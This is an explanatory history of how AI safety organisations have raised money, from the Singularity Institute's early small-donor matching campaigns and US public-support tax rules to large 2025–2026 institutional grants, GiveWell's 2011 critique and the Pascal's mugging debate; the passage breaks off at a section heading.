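# How AI safety organisations won donors: from small gifts to large institutional grants

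## AI safety charities and the people who fund them

AI safety organisations are nonprofits and university groups whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon, to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The groups have depended on donations from the start. The oldest, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened in 2000 with money from small donors and a few rich patrons, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. As late as 2014, MIRI and one Oxford institute did almost all of the work in the field, and they spent under $2 million between them that year. The field's main funders expect to give well over $1 billion in 2026.

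Some AI safety charities do technical research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended (alignment), how to work out what is happening inside them (interpretability), or how to test them for dangerous abilities before release (evaluation). Others write policy proposals, bring scientists from different countries together, or train people who want to enter the field. Very little of this work has paying customers. A policy paper is free to read, and any research that lowers the odds of a catastrophe benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, but a group that wants to criticise those companies, or to work on a problem they have no commercial reason to solve, usually needs money from elsewhere.

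Donors to many charities can find out roughly what their money achieved, but donors trying to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot. Someone who pays for malaria nets can count the nets, send surveyors to see who sleeps under them, and look up the trials that measured how many deaths nets prevent. Environmental groups can track carbon dioxide emissions or water quality. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that extinction can happen only once, so there are no past cases to learn from, and that if it never happens, nobody can easily tell which grant helped or whether any did.

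Donors cannot be sure that a grant helps rather than harms, because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable and so bring the danger closer. Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, which shut down one of its core programmes over serious doubts about whether its effects had been good or bad. Donors therefore rely on indirect indicators, and which ones they trust depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop, so two people with the same values can reach opposite verdicts on the same grant. In the early years, donors also lacked the usual signs of competence, because the field had no degree courses and no record of success.

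Grantmakers often cite later funding from other donors as proof that a grant succeeded. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal to donors, argues that a few successes can prove the value of regranting, which means giving money to chosen individuals who then decide which projects receive it. One of its examples is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that got a research group called Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. This is decent evidence that the regrantors can spot people who will impress a bigger funder, but much weaker evidence that anybody is safer. Selecting successes afterwards also leaves the failures uncounted.

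### Effective altruism and two of its terms

Much of the field's money has come through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where gifts and careers do the most good. Its funders choose certain problems, called cause areas, as standing fields for their grants, and AI risk has had to compete for that status with problems that are already causing harm. According to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), the movement spent $416 million in 2019. Global health received 44% of it, farm animal welfare 13%, and AI risk 10%, about the same as biosecurity. In a 2020 survey of attendees at a leaders' meeting, the ideal share for AI came out at 28%, compared with the estimated 13% of the movement's money and labour combined that it was receiving.

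An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could use effectively on top of what it already expects to receive. An excellent charity may have none if one rich donor covers its whole budget. Effective altruists make the same point about research, arguing that a grant to one team achieves little if ten others were about to find the same result.

Whether the field can use more money depends partly on who is available to choose the grants. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a public database of projects in need of money, the team wrote that the field was about to receive billions but had too few people able to distribute the money, especially in small grants. Their first round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received a share of the $1 million available, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of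 who funds what.

### Who pays, and what they ask to see

Small donors have no staff and little time, and mostly ask for something to read. On Manifund, they can read project proposals, which are open to anyone. Donors who would rather not judge proposals can back a regrantor instead.

Rich donors can fund work because they believe in a cause or have a hunch about a person. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has published a list of what he wants to support, from certification of data centres to off-switches for AI. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. His fund asks applicants for one to three pages and a CV, and aims to give a first response within 21 days.

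Foundations employ programme staff, who need to be able to give written reasons for their grants. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and made AI risk a priority in the decade before the name change. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff find most grantees through their own research rather than through applications, and its AI grants have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academics who respond to its calls for proposals.

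Pooled funds collect money from several donors and let a few evaluators choose the grants, so donors must decide which evaluators to trust. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, publishes the names of fifteen of its evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Tallinn gives, used twelve that year, two of them anonymous. The Astralis Foundation promotes its independence to donors. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says no single donor dominates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, opens its private funds to people giving over $100,000 and looks for at least $1 million a year from those who want its advice.

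Governments and companies tend to fund institutions. AI Forge, a programme of two US research agencies, accepts abstracts only from American universities and awards about $1.5 million for a year's work. Mercor, which runs a platform of paid experts, has committed $5 million to safety research, but applicants must be in the United States or Britain and the money goes to their employer. An outsider with no employer cannot apply to either programme, but can get a small grant from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in five days on average.

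Established groups raise money from several sources. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists $451,000 from SFF in October 2026, $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025, a Schmidt Sciences grant for a set of mathematics problems, and $100,000 from the researcher Carl Shulman in 2023.

### Fundable and respectable

An AI safety organisation can be fundable without being respectable, though accounts of the field's growth often conflate the two. It is fundable when someone will pay for it. It is respectable when a cautious outsider, such as a programme officer at a general foundation or an official who answers to a minister, can pay for it without embarrassment. One convinced millionaire is enough to make a group fundable, but respectability depends on the good opinion of people with no special interest in AI risk, such as professors, journalists and trustees.

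The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for a series of meetings at which leading scientists from around the world discuss AI risks. Packard filed the later grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". These sums are small by Coefficient Giving's standards, but a trustee who has never heard of AI alignment could approve such a grant because it resembles other grants for scientific diplomacy.

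Donors will fund plenty of work that institutions are reluctant to be associated with. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that started in 2017 and specialised in small grants, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers blamed this partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. Several of them plan to keep making grants through other funds, which suggests that the problem was the institution around the fund rather than a lack of willingness to pay. A researcher's standing with funders can also change quickly. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over his public statements, although he had received an earlier grant through the same fund.

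Public attention does not lead directly to funding. Several years of headlines about AI had produced few new large donors by July 2026, when the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) had been in the field for a long time.

### How much money

Nobody keeps official accounts for the field. The early figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covered organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machines far more capable than people. The sums for 2025 and 2026 are totals of Manifund's rows.

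| Year | Sum | Author | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending, including the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending by more than 50 organisations, with rough guesses for companies |
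| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Centre for Effective Altruism | A loose forecast of spending, also quoted as about $9 million |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruism grants only |
| 2023 | roughly $80 million | Open Philanthropy's grants database; Manifund | Grants by Open Philanthropy (about $46 million), SFF ($33 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($5–6 million), less overlap |
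| 2024 | no full total | Manifund | SFF gave $41 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5–6 million; Open Philanthropy is missing |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Manifund | Giving by eight funders |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion (expected) | Manifund | Plans and estimates for thirteen funders |

These rows count money in different ways, so they do not form a single series. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money when researchers spent it, whereas the later rows mostly count grants when a funder makes them. Large grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot covers three, but all of it is counted in 2025. 80,000 Hours dealt with this by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, then adding a guess for all other funders. A single gift can also dominate a year's total. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth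 about $665 million on paper, which would have been far larger than the amounts in the surrounding rows.

Only the early rows include company research. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the cost of each company researcher at about $300,000 a year, and warned that when someone left a nonprofit for OpenAI, their cost in the totals rose roughly tenfold, regardless of any change in their output. But leaving companies out means the 2026 total excludes computing time that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised for safety and security research in Britain, which Nvidia values at $250 million over five years.

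Funding totals also depend on what counts as "AI safety". Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $409 million by adding its AI fund to a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and training was $351 million. Its $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general. SFF's totals include other causes too; according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of its 2025 round went to AI. Some money is also counted twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, though Manifund doubts that this changes the broad picture.

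Manifund runs Trace, a database of grants, and warns that its totals for funders who do not report their giving are best guesses. Public databases also lag behind actual grantmaking. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco first reported a steady decline in effective altruism's grants after 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing sources and one noted that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

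The figures for 2026 are the most doubtful. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's giving for the year at roughly $350 million, by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website. By November the estimate was $200 million, taken from a hiring page that Longview had since removed. SFF had announced $20–40 million for the year, but its main round alone came to $63 million. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is $250 million, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants included in it.

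None of these faults could account for the growth itself. The 2025 total is more than 300 times the 2014 total, and would still be over 150 times as large if half of it were error. Changes from one row to the next are less reliable, and the increase between 2023 and 2025 is partly due to the larger number of funders counted. Even with these faults, the figures show that funding is concentrated, with Coefficient Giving accounting for about 72% of the 2025 total. Campos and Schiff warn that a movement with so few wealthy donors takes on whatever risks those donors carry.

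## 2000–2011: small donors, matching campaigns and a few rich patrons

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in the US state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky was 20 and had already published several plans for a superhuman AI online. The founders meant to build one, and until 2006 they gave the Institute's main purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" meant that the machine would have benevolent goals, and "self-improving" that it could repeatedly rewrite its own design, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. Futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence.

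The Institute began taking donations in April 2001, once it had charitable status and could offer American donors a tax deduction. On 8 April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, a post to a mailing list, that people could donate by cheque or PayPal. In a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". It planned to design and teach a "seed AI" that would grow into the first AI more capable than a human.

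This reads more like a pitch for a start-up than an appeal for a safety charity. Donors in 2001 were funding an attempt to build AI, in the hope that the Institute would build it first and build it well. The Institute made little progress. It started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. That spring Yudkowsky told supporters he still needed an executive director and some bright programmers.

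According to Timelines Wiki, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If that is right, building one quickly could easily cause a disaster, and the hard part is getting its goals right beforehand. The mission stated on the Institute's tax forms changed more slowly. From 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems a person can. In 2010 the Institute added the aims of fostering a research community and improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

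The Institute still wanted to build AI after the wording changed. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, who was working on general AI, its director of research, and in 2008 it helped him found OpenCog, an open-source project to build it. People who gave that year because they feared advanced AI were therefore also supporting an organisation that had just helped start a project to create it. Two years later Goertzel published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

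### Peter Thiel and the matching challenges

Tyler Emerson, who had a background in nonprofit management and fundraising, became executive director in 2004. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people had recently made fortunes from the internet. One of them was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. In December 2005 he backed the Institute's first matching challenge, a campaign in which larger donors promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Other donors' gifts reached his $100,000 limit by February 2006, and Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisors in the last week of the campaign.

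The Institute used the same device at least four more times by the end of 2011.

| Dates | Announced sum | Backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | $100,000 | Peter Thiel | Met |
| From 10 May 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel, for half of the matching money, and others | No result in Timelines Wiki |
| To 28 February 2010 | $100,000 | A group of matching donors | Met |
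| 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Met, making $250,000 with the match |
| Summer 2011, to 31 August | $125,000 | Nineteen named backers, one of them a married couple | No result in Timelines Wiki |

The 2007 campaign was the most ambitious, and its outcome is the least clear. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* carried the announcement, which named Thiel as the backer. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a backer who pledged $200,000, plus another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. But a matching pledge is only an upper limit on what the backer will give, and Timelines Wiki, which records the first campaign as a success, has no entry for this one. We therefore can't assume that the Institute received the $400,000.

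Thiel remained the main donor. In early 2011 the Institute's staff told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that they had raised $500,000–700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (GiveWell 2011). But he never treated AI as his main cause. In September 2006, seven months after the first challenge closed, he announced $3.5 million for anti-ageing research through the Methuselah Foundation, and in 2008 he pledged $500,000 to a new institute that aimed to found independent cities at sea. Supporters cited his backing as evidence of Yudkowsky's ability, though sceptics could point out that Yudkowsky had not persuaded his biggest donor that AI mattered most.

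Fight Aging! called the Institute probably the closest thing the Methuselah Foundation had to a friendly competitor, since the two charities shared major donors, volunteers and places to raise money. Their common supporters were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. These supporters did not dismiss the idea of superhuman AI, but there were few of them, and they had other expensive causes to fund.

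In December 2010 Thiel tried to recruit other donors. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes an evening at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where eight groups, including the Singularity Institute, each had about five minutes to present their goals to his wealthy friends. Thiel's foundation promised to match gifts made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per person for each group. The reporter, Wade Roush, guessed that 200 people came, in which case the foundation would have paid at most $1.6 million, including up to $200,000 to the Institute.

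Thiel admitted to his guests that the groups' plans might sound "really weird and really strange", and argued that anything truly new will look weird at first. Many bad ideas look weird too, so donors could not use this argument to judge whether the plans were good, though it did remove embarrassment as a reason to refuse. Thiel could make the Institute fundable, but his endorsement was unlikely to make it respectable because it began by conceding that the plans might sound weird.

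The Institute had so little money that a single theft could hurt it. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, more than small donors gave in the entire 2010 matching challenge. By the end of the year the Institute had made her its chief compliance officer, and it later recovered part of the money through legal action.

### The argument for giving

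In 2007 the Institute told donors that it existed to confront an "urgent challenge - the opportunity and the risk". By the winter of 2010 it was making a fuller argument to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar. It argued that machines more intelligent than people might design still more intelligent successors, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that could change the world as much as human intelligence already had, for better or worse. Because very few people were working on this, it said, a small gift to them might do more good than the same gift anywhere else.

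Evans, who ran a mobile software start-up, had given to the Institute for years. Tallinn, who had only recently begun to support it, wrote the testimonial. He said that humanity would hand over control of history to machines this century and had "only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found nobody on his side of the planet who took the problem as seriously, so he was prepared to follow the Institute across ten time zones. MIRI announced that other donors had given the full $125,000 that he and Evans had promised to match, and that the combined $250,000 would pay for its operations in 2011.

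Some supporters tried to quantify the argument. In 2011 they discussed a presentation with an estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. With about 7 billion people alive, that equals a one-in-900-million chance of preventing human extinction per dollar. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, so for the estimate to hold, doubling its budget for a year would need to have a roughly 1-in-1,800 chance of preventing extinction. One supporter who did this calculation rounded the result to 1 in 2,000. He thought it was not obviously crazy, though higher than he would grant a group merely because it claimed to be reducing the risk.

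The calculation explains why believers found ordinary scepticism unpersuasive. Even if it overstated the number of lives saved a thousandfold, the Institute would save a life for $125, still far less than the few thousand dollars that charity evaluators usually quote for malaria nets. Critics on the same discussion page objected that nobody had measured any of the inputs, that people are bad at reasoning about such large numbers, and that an argument becomes less likely to be right with each uncertain step. A defender answered that an estimate was the best anyone could have, because warnings that meet a scientific standard might never come.

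I think the critics had the better of this exchange, but only on a narrower point than some of them wanted.

The calculation shows how small an effect would justify the gift, but it is not evidence that the Institute had any effect. Most of the readers who objected already accepted that preventing extinction would be enormously valuable, but doubted that the Institute could do it.

### When a match adds money

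The Institute told donors that a match would double their impact. That holds only if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money. If the matcher would have given the full amount anyway, a small donor's dollar raises the charity's income by one dollar, and if the matcher would have given part of it, by between one and two dollars.

A LessWrong reader questioned the summer 2011 campaign on the grounds that its backers were mostly people who already supported the Institute. If the public failed to match their money, the reader asked, what would they do with it, and why would they not simply donate it at the end? One backer replied that if the campaign reached only 80% of its target, he would give 80% of his $1,100 and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. His employer, Microsoft, would match whatever he gave, so each outside dollar within his part of the challenge would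 bring in two more. However, he called the plan non-binding, and his part was less than 1% of the $125,000.

The larger backers probably needed less persuading. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000 since 2000, including the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Evans and Richard Schwall, another of the 2011 backers. People who give on that scale over many years are unlikely to withhold $50,000 because strangers were slow to donate. A challenge may still have affected when they gave or how much they gave that year.

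Even a sincere match brings in extra money only until gifts reach its limit, which was $100,000 in the 2010 challenge. About three days before the challenge closed, donors were $11,840 short, and someone who gave then could reasonably expect a matching dollar. But if other donors were certain to reach the limit anyway, a gift made before then brought in no extra matching money.

A match can also raise money by changing what small donors do, even if the matcher would have given the money anyway. In 2010 one donor who was torn between the Institute and anti-ageing research sent the Institute another $900 because of the match. This helped the Institute, but whether it did more good overall depends on what the anti-ageing researchers would have done with the $900, and on whether the matching money really depended on other donors' gifts.

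### Why small gifts mattered legally

The Institute also wanted small gifts for tax reasons. Under US law, a charity may accept any amount from one person, but it can lose its status as a public charity if it relies on too few donors. The Institute warned donors that it was "running short on public support", though it overstated the rule by saying that the law "prohibits public charities from getting too much support from big donors".

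To pass the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) public support test, a charity must get at least a third of its support from the general public, government bodies and other public charities. Gifts from any one person, foundation or company count as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and the IRS treats spouses and certain other relatives as one donor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the whole of a large gift still counts towards the total, so it raises the total much more than the public part.

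A charity might receive $2.5 million over five years, with $2 million from one donor and $500,000 from many small donors. Under the 2% limit, only $50,000 of the large donor's money counts as public. Public support is therefore $550,000, or 22% of the total, well below the third needed to pass. The charity would need about $413,000 more from small donors to pass. Alternatively, it could have accepted less from the large donor. With $500,000 in small gifts, it could take about $1.1 million from one donor and still pass, or roughly $2.19 for every dollar from small donors.

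This gives a patron an honest reason to make a gift conditional. If a single backer matches small donors dollar for dollar, the charity's public support is 52%, well above the threshold, compared with 2% if the backer gives the same amount and nobody else gives anything. The Institute itself told donors that small gifts allowed it to accept more from its major supporters.

The Institute's explanation used the older four-year period. The IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011) describes the change from the four years before the year in question to the five years ending with that year. Under either rule, one good or bad year matters less than it would if the IRS looked at each year alone.

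A charity whose public support falls below a third can still qualify as a public charity if the share is at least 10% and it shows that it is public in character. The IRS explains how in *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, using a charity at 15% as an example. The regulations require such a charity to keep trying to attract new public or government support, and a continuous programme of public fundraising meets this requirement. The charity at 22% could try this route, and regular matching challenges would help its case. A charity that fails both tests for two years running becomes a private foundation, which must pay tax on its investment income and file a different annual return. The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, warns that donors may find private foundations unattractive.

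The Institute had good reason to worry about relying on a few donors. Reinhart (2011), an outsider who had never given to it, examined its tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* and found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue. He wanted a broader donor base and noted that it was already improving.

### The Summits and LessWrong

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and the Institute held another every year from 2007 to 2012. Scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists spoke on subjects well beyond the risks of AI, so people could attend without having any opinion about the Institute. The 2010 Summit in San Francisco had 22 speakers and drew more than 600 people. The events roughly paid for themselves, so they were a cheap way to meet people with money and an interest in the future. In its summer 2011 appeal, the Institute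 asked readers in a single sentence to donate towards the next Summit and to register for it.

LessWrong reached people more slowly and kept them longer. Yudkowsky set it up as a community site in February 2009, after writing about rationality on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Readers came for essays on how to think clearly and came across the argument about AI along the way. Many of the Institute's visiting fellows first heard of it there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a novel about a rationalist Harry Potter, and in later surveys at least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 named the novel as their first contact with the organisation.

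It is hard to tell whether attending a Summit led someone to give, but donors on LessWrong announced their gifts in public. During the last days of the 2010 challenge, more than 45 people gave over $4,500 in response to a single appeal, about $100 each. One regular reader who never posted gave $100 to repay the community. A donor in India gave $500, about 3% of his yearly income after tax. A Russian donor took almost two months to send $1,450 because an online payment system had daily limits. Others said they were posting the amount in the hope of encouraging someone else to give.

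Some supporters went much further. One gave 22.5% of his gross income to the Institute in 2010, and another gave $5,100, the whole balance of his bank account, in 2011. When a student asked whether to pay off loans before donating, another member consulted Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, and reported that money now was worth more to the Institute than student-loan interest, so anyone who could give now should. This advice follows if you believe that humanity's survival may depend on early research, but it is uncomfortable advice to give a student in debt.

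The Institute had taught these several hundred readers to demand evidence for everything, which made them awkward donors. When it listed a "wildly successful" rationality camp among its achievements, one of them asked how anybody would know if the camp had failed, and whether the staff would admit it. Another donated, but first complained that "Donate now" created a false sense of urgency. Rich patrons, by contrast, had asked for very little proof, at least in public.

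### The university route

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the year the Singularity Institute moved to California. Its founding benefactor was James Martin, a British writer and computing consultant, whose gift to the university had created the James Martin 21st Century School. The institute belonged to that school and to the philosophy faculty, and it did not need matching campaigns to open. Because it was part of a British university, it did not have to pass the American public support test, so one rich donor could fund it without putting its legal status at risk.

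Bostrom worried about many of the same dangers as Yudkowsky, but worked as an Oxford academic. His staff held university posts, could apply for ordinary research grants, and published with academic presses. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which included chapters by Yudkowsky. A cautious trustee could read Yudkowsky's case there, beside chapters on other threats to civilisation, without first having to judge the Singularity Institute. Computer scientists were slower to take notice. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

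Bostrom's institute at Oxford offered less than the Singularity Institute to donors who cared only about AI, because it studied existential risk in general, along with subjects such as human enhancement. But donors did compare the two. On LessWrong in 2011, a supporter told a sceptic that he should first decide whether to fund work on existential risk and then choose between the groups doing it, including Oxford's, rather than weigh the Singularity Institute directly against malaria nets.

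A few donors swapped donations so that each institute received money from its own side of the Atlantic, with tax relief that donations from abroad would not have carried. One supporter of the Singularity Institute gave monthly to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and in exchange an American who preferred the Oxford institute gave to the Singularity Institute.

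## 2011–2013: GiveWell's criticism and the Singularity Institute's reforms

The Singularity Institute's rich patrons had asked it for little proof of what their donations achieved. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell to find charities that could provide such proof, wanted much more. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. He later published his notes.

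The staff described a small and scattered operation. Yudkowsky, the best-paid employee at about $80,000 a year, was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Two colleagues were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate the Institute's competence. The Institute spent roughly $500,000 a year, and the staff estimated that Thiel had supplied between 36% and 50% of the past year's income.

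Karnofsky asked whether much more money would let the Institute expand. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans to expand. They said a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork and had no team for it. Their answer amounted to telling a charity evaluator that the Institute had little room for more funding.

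Karnofsky had already written, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. His doubts were about the team. He saw no achievements he would call "impressive", meaning things that many people had tried to do and few had managed. Patents, relevant publications, products that sold, or endorsements from people who understood AI would have counted.

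The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as endorsers, and said that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal without finding one. They were trying to publish more. They said they had few achievements partly because they kept changing direction, and that Flare, the cancelled programming language, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were less willing to develop products, because publishing useful techniques for building AI could help someone else build a dangerous AI first.

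That last answer was consistent with the Institute's beliefs, but it left donors with nothing to inspect. Karnofsky suggested building harmless products such as translation software. A good translation program would have shown that the staff could build AI, though not that they could make it safe.

Karnofsky thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of their phone call that May and the emails that followed. Tallinn admitted knowing little about the Institute's research, and thought it had enough money for what it was doing. He thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky compared work on AI safety at that stage to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like a patient with a terminal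 disease, who does not ask whether the cure will have other uses.

Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that the Institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to whatever actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the steps people took to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Tallinn's analogies justify urgency, but donors still had good reason to ask about this particular team's record before funding it.

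In a comment on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), one reader advised others to study the interview before giving and called the lack of plans for new money a bad sign. The Institute replied that Murray's answers had been "problematic" and that it had since published its plans.

### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that he did not need to believe in the team, because even an infinitesimal chance of saving humanity would justify a gift. He called this "Pascal's mugging", after a puzzle that Yudkowsky had popularised. In the puzzle, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, and he threatens a trillion people, the expected harm from refusing is 1,000 victims. However low you set the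 probability, he can raise the expected harm by threatening more people.

In the comments on his 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to giving when he knew only that the probability seemed very low. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum for a probability even when they cannot give a figure. He added that a voter in an American swing state may have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a case of Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

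In August 2011 he gave a mathematical version of his argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. Amodei worked out the formula, which combines an estimate of how much good an action will do with a "prior", or what you believed before seeing the estimate.

Suppose your prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where one unit is the typical spread in how much good your actions do. Someone then gives you an estimate, X, whose error has a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, takes an average of the two and weights each by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/s², so:

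adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

Karnofsky assumed that a mugger's estimate is so rough that its error is as large as the estimate. If the estimate is X, its adjusted value is then just under 1/X, so bigger threats deserve less attention. Size alone does not count against a claim, since an estimate of 1,000 with a modest error still has an adjusted value of 9.9.

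Karnofsky's formula discounts large claims far more heavily than donors often do. A donor told that an action is worth 1 million might allow a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, feel very cautious, and still value the action at 100. Karnofsky's formula would value it at one-millionth.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should pull rough estimates towards their prior. But he thought the bell curve was the wrong distribution for cases like the mugging, even when applied to the logarithms of the values. Karnofsky replied that most of his own argument did not depend on the distribution's shape.

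Karnofsky was right that his argument doesn't depend on the shape of the prior, but it does depend on the spread. With a variance of 1, an outcome worth X can have a probability of at most about 1/X², whatever the shape, so it can add at most about 1/X to the expected value. Under a prior this narrow, actions worth a thousand times an ordinary good deed are almost impossible. Someone who thinks that a few people in history have done good on that scale would start with a wider prior. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 100 raises the estimate in the last row of the table from 0.001 to about 9.9.

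The choice of prior also matters for ordinary charities. David Barry, a commenter, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. His prior for such a charity would be about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differed ten-thousandfold in cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they differed only tenfold. He later noted that he had left out the adjustment to the $100 estimate.

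Karnofsky did not claim to know the right prior for charities. He relied on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than he could write down, and trusted it more than his formula. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that intuition is often insensitive to differences of several orders of magnitude, which matter most when comparing causes. Outsiders also cannot check an unstated prior. Still, the philosophy blog post *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) welcomed the analysis as support for the view that rough guesses about futuristic technology should count for less than well-established odds of an asteroid strike.

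Under Karnofsky's assumptions, the formula meant that the Institute could win him over by making its estimate more reliable, but not by raising the number of lives at stake from a billion to a trillion. For an estimate of 10, cutting the error from 10 to 1 raises the adjusted value fiftyfold. Independent endorsements and visible achievements could both reduce the error, so he kept asking for them.

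### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

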